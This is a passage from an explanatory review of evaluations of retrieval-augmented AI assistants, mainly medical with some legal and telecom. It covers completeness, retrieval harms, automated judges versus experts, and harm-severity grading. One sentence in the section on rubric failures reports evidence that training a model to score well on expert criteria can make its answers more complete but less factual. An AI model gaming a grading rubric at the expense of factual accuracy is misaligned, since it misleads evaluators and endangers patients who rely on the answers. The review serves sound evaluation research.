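When the retriever missed the evidence for a fact, the models were less likely to mention that fact than if they had received no passages. Llama included 46.7% of these facts without passages and 39.4% when given 16 passages that lacked them. GPT-4o's share fell by much less, 1.7 points. The passages seem to have led the models to focus on what the passages contained and leave out facts they could otherwise have supplied.

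The gain in the top row is harder to interpret. Models often cite a passage for a fact they include, so grouping facts by whether the answer cited their evidence partly groups them by whether the answer included them. This bias also exaggerates the losses in the middle row. It doesn't affect the bottom row, because the search ended before either model began to write.

Most of the omissions had little to do with retrieval. Even without retrieved passages, GPT-4o left out about 40% of the must-have statements and Llama about half. A developer who fixed the retriever would still have to get the model to include more of what it learned in training.

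### Ibuprofen and Poison Ivy

Irrelevant passages also introduced errors. Llama's statements were true 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% of the time when they cited an irrelevant one. The difference was small for GPT-4o (97.1% and 95.2%).

In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study of how the body absorbs and clears the drug. The participants had taken 400 mg, but the study didn't address which dose was safest. A reader who only glanced at the study might see the same number and think that it confirmed the answer.

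Another question was whether poison ivy is contagious. The retriever returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama included some of this material in its medical answer. This material would probably have passed a faithfulness check.

### A repaired system

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both the search and the choice of passages. In their system, the model first answers the question without any passages. The retriever then searches with that answer and its reasoning instead of the original question, so that the search includes medical facts the question doesn't mention. A second model, trained on the 3,200 passages that the medical students had labeled, removes passages that don't appear to contain useful evidence. If it removes all of them, the first model answers without passages.

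The system was tested on 2,374 new multiple-choice questions from five medical benchmarks. The table lists the models in order of their accuracy without retrieval.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
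| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

Ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy for six of the nine models. The repaired system did better than ordinary retrieval for all nine, but its advantage over no retrieval was smaller for stronger models. Compared with no retrieval, it raised the weakest model's accuracy by 6.6 points and GPT-4o's by 0.5 points, a gain that could be due to chance. The two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did best without retrieved passages.

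The harm to GPT-5.4 was larger on 1,278 difficult cases that the medical journal *JAMA* and its sister journals published as challenges for doctors. Ordinary retrieval lowered its accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%, and the repaired system raised it to 84.4%. The repaired system helped the three weaker models tested on these cases by 2.0 to 5.0 points.

Retrieval was more useful on 2,019 real dermatology records from Yale's hospitals, where the models had to suggest diagnoses without a list of options. Llama-3.1-8B's first suggestion matched a recorded diagnosis 8.2 percentage points more often with ordinary retrieval than with none, and 10.5 points more often with the repaired system. The researchers couldn't test GPT-4o or GPT-5.4 on these records because the data had to stay on the hospitals' computers.

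All these tests measured whether the model reached the right answer. For 45 of the *JAMA* cases, experts also judged what Llama-3.1-8B's answers contained, and in 27 of those they judged the retrieved passages too.

| | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| Statements that were true | 88.8% | 87.4% | 91.1% |
| Must-have statements included | 42.8% | 44.2% | 45.4% |
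| Cited passages that were relevant | – | 49.0% | 63.7% |

Compared with no retrieval, the repaired system got five more cases right, but completeness rose by less than three points. Its answers still left out more than half of the must-have statements, and 36.3% of the passages it cited were still irrelevant. With so few cases, the differences between ordinary retrieval and the repaired system in the first three rows could easily be chance. Even so, a developer who looked only at the 71.1% could not have told how much was missing.

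When a system searches with the model's own first answer, a mistake in that answer can lead the search away from the correct diagnosis. In one case involving a child, Llama's leading diagnosis was at first parvovirus B19, a common childhood infection. The retriever then found passages about parvovirus but none about the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne infection ehrlichiosis. The repaired system found no relevant passage for six of the 27 cases, compared with five for ordinary retrieval.

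Dermatologists also reviewed 40 of the hospital records without knowing which system had produced each list of diagnoses. The repaired system most often had an appropriate diagnosis among its first three suggestions. But all three versions of Llama-3.1-8B missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of the 40 cases.

### When the model can't already know the answer

Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what is in textbooks and PubMed, and most of what public exams test, so retrieved passages add little. A misleading passage can still lead the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Some exam questions may also have been in the models' training data, which would make retrieval look less useful than it is. When the researchers removed the few questions that showed signs of memorization, the results hardly changed.

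They don't conclude that strong models can do without retrieval. A model's training doesn't include a guideline that changed last month, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's record, and the benchmarks contain very little such material. The Radio Regulations test fits this explanation, since retrieval clearly helped GPT-4o with rules that a general model is less likely to have learned well.

Retrieval can also let a doctor check an answer, even when it doesn't make the answer more accurate. But this only works if the system cites useful passages, and the repaired system often still didn't.

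Kim and colleagues tested only systems that search once for every question. A system that decides whether to search, or searches again when the first results are poor, might do better. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing any medical assistant with the same model without retrieval, using questions typical of its intended use, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, retriever or collection changes. This advice is easy to follow and should be widely adopted, because retrieval that improved one model's answers may worsen those of its successor.

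### An earlier test in which retrieval helped

Several earlier studies found that retrieval made medical answers more factual. In one, the original K-QA test, Manes and colleagues gave passages from consumer health websites, such as the Mayo Clinic's, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are both now long out of date. They also tried adding three sample questions and answers to the prompt.

| | Must-have statements included | Contradictions per 100 answers | Questions answered |
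|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.2% | 27.9 | 100% |
| With retrieval | 50.5% | 17.9 | 89% |
| With samples | 59.5% | 23.4 | 99.5% |
| With both | 62.9% | 15.4 | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 57.5% | 23.9 | 100% |
| With retrieval | 52.2% | 22.9 | 91.5% |
| With samples | 67.7% | 25.4 | 100% |
| With both | 65.2% | 24.4 | 100% |

Manes and colleagues count a contradiction when a statement in the doctor's answer conflicts with the model's answer, and they call the average number of contradictions the hallucination rate. Retrieval cut this rate by more than a third for GPT-3.5 but made almost no difference to GPT-4, so in this test too the weaker model gained more.

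Answers also scored lower on completeness with retrieval alone, probably because the models refused some questions. A refusal contains no must-have statements, and GPT-3.5 refused 11% of the questions when it had passages. Dividing its 50.5% completeness by the 89% of questions it answered gives 56.7%, about the same as without retrieval. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 57.0%. Refusing may have been the right response when the passages didn't contain the answer.

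The sample answers improved GPT-4's completeness by ten points, more than retrieval did for either model. They showed the model that a good reply goes beyond the literal question, for example by mentioning when to see a doctor. They also increased the average length of its answers from 63 to 133 words.

A gap in the sources can lead to a false answer. In one example, a patient asked about combining Buspar, for anxiety, with Zoloft, an antidepressant. The doctor warned that the combination may raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. The model's answer was that the two drugs have no known major interactions. Manes and colleagues think that the public sources didn't mention the interaction and that the model inferred from this that the combination was safe.

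### What counts as a complete answer

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes several definitions of completeness used in tests of medical answers. An answer may be complete if it contains everything in a reference answer, if it addresses every part of the patient's question, or if it includes everything whose omission could cause harm. If a patient starting methotrexate asks only about the dose and schedule, an answer that gives both but leaves out the pregnancy warning could meet the second definition but would fail the third.

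The best-known set of expert criteria is HealthBench, from 2025. OpenAI developed its 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria with 262 doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion applies to one conversation and is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one.

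score = points earned, minus penalties / all the positive points available

Suppose the positive criteria for a conversation add up to 20 points. An answer that earns 15 of them scores 0.75. If it also includes the advice about warfarin, it loses 8 points and its score falls to 7/20, or 0.35. HealthBench can therefore weight each fact by its importance, while K-QA only sorts facts into two levels of importance.

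The Google overviews that Agnoli and colleagues tested earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness, which covers the key steps, caveats and warning signs that doctors expected. The overviews mostly left out details specific to the question. They met 91% of the general criteria on which doctors had reached a consensus, but only 43% of the criteria written for the particular question. In emergencies, they nearly always (94.9%) told people to seek care with suitable urgency.

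For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had also named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews contained one. In one such case, the error to avoid was checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

HealthBench sets a very high standard for completeness, so a score of 21.6% is not as bad as it sounds. DeLucia and colleagues graded 1,281 of the "ideal" answers that come with the benchmark, giving each positive criterion equal weight and counting an answer as complete if it met at least 75% of its criteria. Of these ideal answers, 77% failed. Only 34% failed on MedExpert, a set of answers in which clinicians marked omissions by how harmful they were. Those answers came from five models, including the weak and very old Llama 2 7B. The difference probably has more to do with how completeness is defined than with the quality of the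 answers.

The overviews averaged 283 words, and Agnoli and colleagues think their short length partly explains why they were less complete than the best chatbot answers. In the comparisons that Feng and colleagues analyzed, doctors judged completeness without a list of required facts. Every system, including OpenEvidence, won more of these comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer. The doctors may have rewarded useful additions or taken length as a sign of completeness.

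The information an answer needs can also depend on the country. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with criteria from doctors, counts it as a failure if an answer omits the signs of an emergency or doesn't meet expectations specific to China, such as local guidelines and access to care. An answer that a US doctor considers complete may therefore fail.

| Test | What a complete answer has to do |
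|---|---|
| Manes and colleagues (K-QA) | Contain every must-have statement from a doctor's answer |
| Kim and colleagues | The same, with GPT-4o choosing the must-have statements for the exam questions |
| HealthBench | Meet doctors' weighted criteria for the conversation |
| MedExpert | Leave out nothing that could cause more than mild harm |
| Feng and colleagues | Address the question more completely than a rival answer, in a doctor's opinion |
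| *ClinConsensus* | Meet doctors' criteria, including local requirements |

### Newer models on doctors' criteria

Doctors' answers are also incomplete by these standards. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, covers clinicians' work, such as consultations, documentation and research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a score of 43.7 for answers that doctors wrote with unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, which can search millions of peer-reviewed sources.

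The 11-point gain does not necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy. The product may differ from the plain model in more than search, and The Decoder notes that the cause of the gain is unclear. The tasks also differ, since the newer test includes looking up research, while the exam questions mostly require established knowledge. OpenAI built both the benchmark and the product, so an independent comparison with search switched on and off would be valuable.

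In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above other doctors' answers on qualities including completeness. They also found fewer cases in which the model missed a warning sign or failed to refer someone for care. OpenAI didn't report how the model did without web search, so it's unclear whether retrieval contributed.

### Errors that a checklist doesn't anticipate

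Even a thorough list of required facts can miss dangerous answers. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one clinical error in each of a set of answers to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and another medical benchmark. Clinicians who reviewed a sample said that about 80% of the errors would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the altered answers often got the same score as the originals. One error multiplied a safe dose by a hundred but barely changed the score.

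The criteria worked best when they named a specific fact to check, and less well on errors their writers hadn't expected, such as an unsupported extra diagnosis. An assistant can include every must-have statement and then add a dangerous one that no criterion covers. Farrow and colleagues also cite evidence that training a model to score well on such criteria can make its answers more complete but less factual.

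Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, recommend scoring completeness separately from correctness. They also recommend giving more weight to omissions that could cause serious harm, because in one study they review, leading models met 80% to 90% of the simple criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety.

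## Can an automated judge replace the expert?

Even good criteria give unreliable results if an automated judge applies them wrongly. At Ericsson, for example, Mistral-7B rejected a claim that the retrieved passage stated almost word for word. Several teams have since compared newer judges with experts who graded the same answers.

### Checking claims about two European laws

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, tested RefChecker, the tool that RAGChecker uses to split answers into claims and compare each claim with a text. Their benchmark, ClaimRAG-LAW, has 317 questions with reference answers, 149 in English on the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers from the text of the laws. An independent expert with a doctorate in law spent 55 hours checking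 the questions, answers and claims.

RefChecker labels each claim as supported by a passage, contradicted by it, or neutral. For example, the GDPR gives a company 72 hours, where feasible, to report a data breach to the regulator. If a passage contains only that rule, it supports a claim that the deadline is 72 hours and contradicts a claim that it is a week. A claim about the size of the fine is neutral, because the passage doesn't mention fines.

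The researchers used RefChecker to extract 968 claims from 152 of the reference answers. The expert accepted 838 of these (87%) as complete and coherent. Elsewhere the paper reports 837 valid claims out of 851 (98%). Splitting answers into claims worked well by either count, although neither count would include any claims the tool missed.

The expert then labeled the valid claims, and RefChecker labeled the same ones. The table turns the published percentages into approximate counts.

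| Law and label | Expert's count | RefChecker's count | Same claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, supported | 295 | 256 | 217 |
| GDPR, neutral | 151 | 160 | 109 |
| GDPR, contradicted | 7 | 38 | 1 |
| Civil code, supported | 284 | 262 | 234 |
| Civil code, neutral | 77 | 90 | 48 |
| Civil code, contradicted | 24 | 33 | 8 |

RefChecker was poor at spotting contradictions. On the GDPR, it flagged about 38 claims as contradicted but caught only one of the seven real contradictions. On the civil code, it flagged about 33 and caught 8 of 24. Its F1 scores for contradictions were 4.4% on the GDPR and 28.1% on the civil code.

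These shares are based on very few cases. One more catch on the GDPR would have doubled the share found, from 14% to 29%. Even on the civil code, the true share could plausibly be from about 16% to 55%. The false alarms are firmer evidence, since about 62 of the 71 flags were wrong.

Contradictions were rare because the claims came from answers that the expert had already accepted as correct. A test with deliberately wrong answers would better measure how well RefChecker detects contradictions. RefChecker also ran on a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so a current model may do much better. Some of the disagreements may have arisen because RefChecker and the expert checked the claims against different text. The expert used the part of the law that the question came from, while RefChecker, according to the paper, used "the retrieved contexts".

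A faithfulness score doesn't depend on whether an unsupported claim is neutral or contradicted. RefChecker did better when it only had to separate supported claims from the rest, but it still got about a quarter of the GDPR claims and a fifth of the civil code claims wrong. On the GDPR, it accepted about 39 claims that the expert had not labeled as supported and rejected about 78 that the expert had. These errors partly cancel out in an average, so the average is a better guide than the verdict on any one claim. Faithfulness on the GDPR would be 57% by RefChecker's labels and 65% by the expert's, and on the civil code it would be 68% and 74%.

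Das and colleagues also used RAGChecker to score eight assistants. With the same vector retriever, GPT-5 had an F1 of 60.7% on the GDPR questions and GPT-4o had 58.3%. This 2.4-point gap may mean little because so many of RAGChecker's verdicts are wrong.

The paper has other inconsistencies. At one point it gives the number of questions as 394, although GPT-4 wrote only 369 before the expert removed any. It also states that keyword retrieval consistently beat vector retrieval in both languages, but not all of its French results support this. Neither problem affects the contradiction counts. More importantly, only one expert labeled the claims, so nobody knows how many labels a second expert would have changed.

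### Narrow questions and reference answers

Judges have done much better on simple questions. Butler and Butler credit the 99% accuracy of the GPT-5.2 judge in their legal benchmark to clear instructions and yes-or-no marks that left as little room for interpretation as possible. They don't say how many verdicts they checked for this figure. If it is right, the judge gets about one mark in 100 wrong. That error rate hardly matters for the gap of 18 correct answers between two of their embedding models, but it is almost as large as the average difference of 1.6 points between their two language models.

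In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, the judge decided whether a diagnosis matched the recorded one. A physician agreed with it in 96.5% of 200 cases. Most disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis had to be, such as whether "possible lung infection or tumor progression" matches "pneumonia".

A reference answer helps because the judge only has to compare two texts, rather than know the medicine or the law. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on questions about statutes, provided an official answer to every question. Two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's answers by hand and agreed closely (kappa 0.88). They say they could do this without specialized legal training because they had the official answers and legal documents.

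The table shows how the automated judge's marks compared with the researchers', as a percentage of all answers.

| | Researchers: correct | Researchers: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8 | 27.1 |

The automated judge and the researchers agreed on 88.3% of answers. Nearly all the disagreements were answers that the judge, grading too strictly, had marked wrong. Many of these were consistent with the official answer but vague. As a result, the assistant's accuracy was 62% by the judge's grading and 72% by the researchers'.

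A judge's errors are fairly easy to manage when they run mostly in one direction. If a person regraded only the answers that this judge marked as failing, they would read 38% of the answers and find more than 90% of its mistakes. The same procedure would miss most of a lenient judge's mistakes. A developer therefore needs to know which way a judge errs as well as how often.

### How often experts agree with each other

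An automated judge's agreement with experts means little unless we know how often the experts agree with each other. Wu and colleagues measured both for SourceCheckup, their tool for checking medical citations, using 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three doctors 88% of the time, while any two of the doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average.

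GPT-4's agreement with the majority verdict doesn't mean that it was better than a doctor, because a majority verdict removes some individual slips and is therefore easier to agree with than a single person's. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors 85%, 88% and 81% of the time, an average of about 85%, which is about as often as they agreed with each other. The paper's description also suggests that the doctors may have seen GPT-4's verdict before giving their own, which could have made them more likely to agree with it.

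Wu and colleagues ran two further checks. On 100 pairs from answers by Claude 2.1, agreement was 89%, so GPT-4 didn't seem to favor its own answers. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements from GPT-4 with web search that the checker had marked as unsupported, and confirmed 105 of them. This is good evidence that the checker was usually right when it marked a statement as unsupported, but the sample included no statements it had accepted, so it couldn't show whether any of those were unsupported.

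VeriFact, a more recent checker, compares statements about a patient with the patient's electronic health record. According to the trade publication HLTH (2026), it agreed with clinicians 93.2% of the time in a test of more than 13,000 statements about 100 patients, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. The same caution applies if the researchers compared VeriFact with the clinicians' combined verdict. The health record may also be wrong or incomplete.

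Kim and colleagues had a second person repeat a random sample of each kind of judgment in their study of medical retrieval. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

| Question for the annotators | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Did this reference come from this retrieved passage? | 0.93 |
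| Does this passage support this must-have statement? | 0.76 |
| Does this answer include this must-have statement? | 0.74 |
| Is this statement true? | 0.51 |

People can answer the first three questions by comparing two texts, but the last often requires medical knowledge that neither text contains. Narrow questions seem to help human graders for the same reason they help automated ones. The agreement of 0.74 for completeness is slightly overstated because the researchers counted full and partial mentions as the same. The 0.51 for factuality could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.64.

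Two doctors can agree on more than 95% of statements and still have an alpha of 0.51, because alpha compares their disagreement with the amount expected by chance. Suppose each doctor marks 5% of statements as false. By chance alone, they would disagree on 9.5% of statements (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). With an alpha of 0.51, they disagree on 49% of that amount, or about 4.7% of statements.

But most of that agreement is about true statements. In this example, both doctors mark the same 2.7% of statements as false, while at least one marks 7.3% as false. They agree on little more than a third of the statements that either marks as false. An automated judge could likewise match a doctor on 95% of statements and still disagree about most of those that either marks as false.

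In practice, disagreement among experts limits how closely an automated judge can match them. If two doctors disagree about whether a statement is true, no judge can match both. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 studies, found that on complex reasoning, models agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. The result is encouraging, but it also means that a single doctor's marks are an unreliable standard for such tasks. Having several doctors grade each answer and settle their differences provides a better standard.

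### Newer models on open-ended questions

Some newer judges have reached this ceiling, but not reliably. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave three models the scoring instructions from published studies of clinical reasoning and compared their scores with the physicians' scores. The models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, all have newer successors. They scored diagnoses and treatment plans, and the test didn't involve citations.

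| Set of cases | Agreement between physicians | Best model's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency department | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* case records | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Grey Matters treatment cases | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The last column makes the models look better than they would in practice, because it shows the best one for each set, chosen after the results were known. A developer has to choose a judge beforehand. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, but Claude and GPT-5 agreed on only 28% to 30%. Those cases are scored on a 19-point scale, so many of the disagreements may have been small.

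A fixed correction wouldn't solve the problem. Claude gave the lowest average score of the three on the journal's case records, 71% where physicians gave 88%. On the emergency cases it gave the highest, 82% where physicians gave 78%. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic tendency for the models to favor their own answers in the four sets where they could test this.

Omissions are even harder for an automated judge to find. DeLucia and colleagues asked three models, including GPT-5 Mini, to distinguish complete medical answers from incomplete ones. They measured performance with AUC, the chance that a judge rates a random incomplete answer as worse than a random complete one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best AUC was 0.66 on HealthBench and 0.56 on MedExpert. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judge would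 have saved them almost no work.

One method was to have the model write a checklist for each MedExpert question and then grade the answer against it. With this method, GPT-5 Mini flagged practically every incomplete answer, but it also flagged nearly all the complete ones. Only 34% of the answers it flagged were incomplete, the same share as in the whole set.

The same method worked far better on HealthBench, where doctors had already written the criteria, with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues set these results aside as circular, because GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to decide which answers were complete. The results therefore can't show that the judges agree with doctors, but they do show that different models apply a given list of criteria in much the same way. This suggests that the hard part is knowing which criteria to include.

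Even when an automated judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one example, the clinician cited a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge cited missing advice on when to seek help and the lack of any mention of conditions such as preeclampsia. A developer who counted only the verdicts would record this as agreement and might then add the wrong information.

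Other medical studies also found that agreement between AI judges and experts depends on the question. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study that compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria, where even the best judge matched the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria. In another study it cites, more than 400 physicians rated real cases, and their ratings differed substantially from those of AI judges. *AI Consilium* recommends testing a judge separately on each criterion, since one that is good at checking facts may be poor at assessing safety.

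Automated judges of legal text show similar variation. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a test of AI-written appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. Their scores correlated with the automated judge's at 0.77 for consistency of the verdict but only 0.45 for consistency of the facts. A judge this weak on facts would be a poor choice for measuring hallucinations, although the paper calls the overall agreement robust. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), older open models mostly reached only fair agreement with one legal expert about explanations of human rights rulings, but the test's 30 documents are too few for a reliable figure.

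### Panels and trained judges

Combining several judges may help. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study in which a panel of three models agreed with expert marks better than its best member did. The gain was up to 0.15 in weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large differences more than small ones.

Panels did less well in medicine, where the clinical comparison that *AI Consilium* cites found only limited improvement. In Buckley and colleagues' test, combining Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 gave 83% agreement on the journal's case records, compared with 87% for GPT-5 alone. A panel works best when its members make different mistakes. On the landmark cases, the panel reached 44%, compared with 68% for Gemini, probably because Claude and GPT-5 outweighed Gemini, the only judge that scored like the physicians.

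Training a judge on experts' marks worked better. Buckley and colleagues built PrecepTron by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, a model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, on 2 to 46 cases per task. Agreement with physicians rose on all five sets, by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the journal's case records it rose from 82% to 92%, which matched the physicians' agreement with each other. On the landmark cases it rose from 46% to 61% after training on 93 scored answers to only two cases.

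Adding scored examples to the prompt was less reliable. It helped on some sets but lowered agreement on the NEJM Healer cases from 76% to 67%.

Kim and colleagues saw a similar benefit from training when they built a filter to remove irrelevant medical passages. Without special training, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.44 against the experts' labels. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.52, which rose to 0.62 after training on those labels. Even the trained filter made many mistakes, but the comparison suggests that a modest set of expert labels can help more than a larger model.

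A trained judge also learns the experts' habits, including any leniency. Buckley and colleagues report that PrecepTron gave one borderline answer full marks, possibly because the physicians whose scores it learned from had been generous. They also used PrecepTron to grade GPT-5 on only the opening of each case from the medical journal. With about 40 words or fewer, GPT-5 got credit for 42% of cases if the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten, but only 12% if it had to come first. The researchers suspect that some scoring rules reward good guesses. If so, a judge that reproduced the physicians' marks perfectly would reward them too.

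## How should a test count rare and harmful errors?

Faithfulness and factual correctness scores count a wrong dose and a wrong approval date as one error each, even when the judge marks every claim correctly. To separate them, someone has to grade each error by the harm it could do. The worst errors are also rare, so a test of ordinary size may contain none of them.

### Major and minor errors

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors graded errors in clinical notes that GPT-4, now an old model, wrote from consultation transcripts. The task involved no retrieval, but the notes could add unsupported statements or leave facts out, as a retrieval-augmented assistant's answers can. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as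 major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

| | Number | Share of sentences | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | 191 | 1.47% of 12,999 in the notes | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.45% of 49,590 in the transcripts | 286 (17%) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to affect care, which is true when comparing individual errors. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Removing every hallucination would still leave 77% of the major errors.

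These totals combine 18 versions of the system, some much worse than others, so they don't describe any one product. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose software they were improving.

Grading errors as major or minor is easy. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a Japanese hospital graded 10 of 19 hallucinations and the only omission as major. But "major" covers everything from a change of antibiotic to a death, so Asgari and colleagues also placed major errors on a grid that combines likelihood with consequence, a method borrowed from the safety assessment of medical devices. On the grid's consequence scale, which partly reflects how many patients an error affects, one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic". The lowest likelihood grade covers everything below 1%, which is too coarse for software that writes thousands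 of notes a day.

Most researchers don't grade harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients. Researchers who do grade harm should report the number of errors at each grade. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but an average can hide a few dangerous ones.

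### One scale for omissions and bad advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with tests from spring 2026) has the most detailed grading of medical harm. The researchers adapted 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. For each case they listed about 42 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three doctors rated every action from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential). The rating determines what counts as an error and how serious it is.

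| Doctors' rating | What counts as an error | Grade of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Leaving the action out | Severe, moderate or mild |
| 4 to 6 | Neither choice | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Recommending the action | Mild, moderate or severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe; otherwise it counts as moderate. This prevents one cautious doctor from inflating the number of severe errors, but an omission that two of the three consider severe also counts as moderate.

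In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and consulting her oncologist and an allergist, and the automated grader found no errors in this advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the infusion, but giving it more slowly and after drugs to prevent a reaction.

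In the NOHARM study, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error, depending on the system, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Four retrieval-augmented tools for clinicians had the lowest error rates among the 24 systems in the main analysis. This is encouraging, but the researchers compared whole products, not the same model with and without retrieval, so something other than retrieval may explain the result. They also didn't check citations.

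The grader also often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The grader still agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.80 versus 0.78).

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a panel of language models to grade medical harm because expert ratings take a long time to collect. Such panels have performed unevenly on other medical grading, so a developer should compare a panel's grades with doctors' ratings before relying on it.

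### What exists in law and telecoms

No published study appears to have had lawyers grade a legal research assistant's errors by severity. The closest equivalent is *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from the company Scale AI. Lawyers wrote its 500 legal tasks, which don't require retrieval. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, and the lawyers assigned every criterion to one of six levels. Meeting a "critically important" criterion adds 8 to 10 points, and meeting a "critically detrimental" one subtracts 8 to 10. The best of 20 models scored 0.50 in November 2025.

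Positive points can offset the penalty for a harmful error. If a task has 100 positive points available, an answer that earns 90 and loses 10 for a critically detrimental error scores 0.80. A shorter answer that earns 75 and has no such error scores 0.75, although many lawyers would prefer it.

In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose a veto for harmful errors. They would grade legal claims as low, medium or high risk, with deadlines, custody, detention and immigration status in the high group. An answer that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law would get zero for its handling of the question, whatever else it got right. They tried their labels on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so the scheme still needs testing on real products.

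Some researchers use a language model to grade how severe each error is. *HalluDetect* (2025) describes a checker for legal chatbots in which a model rates each hallucination from 1 to 5, and the software discards those rated below 4. The checker's hallucination rate therefore leaves out minor errors and any serious ones the model underrated.

In telecoms too, nobody appears to have published a test in which engineers grade the errors in an assistant's written answers by their consequences. *Building Telecom Language Models with RSOD* (2026) comes close. It uses an automated judge to give five separate marks from 0 to 5, including marks for hallucination, completeness and operational usefulness. But an answer with an invented command could get 0 for hallucination and still total 20 out of 25.

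*WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines catastrophic errors by rule. Its tasks are mostly calculations, where an answer within 1% of the reference earns full credit and one more than 10% away earns nothing. An answer also earns nothing if it is in the wrong unit, even if the number matches, or if it is wrong by a factor of ten or more. Confusing dBm with dBW, two units of radio power, produces a thousandfold error and could leave an area without coverage.

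By their count, 23% of all errors were catastrophic. The score doesn't separate these from milder errors, since a value 12% too high also gets zero. An operator would have to look at the separate count of catastrophic errors.

### Choosing the weights

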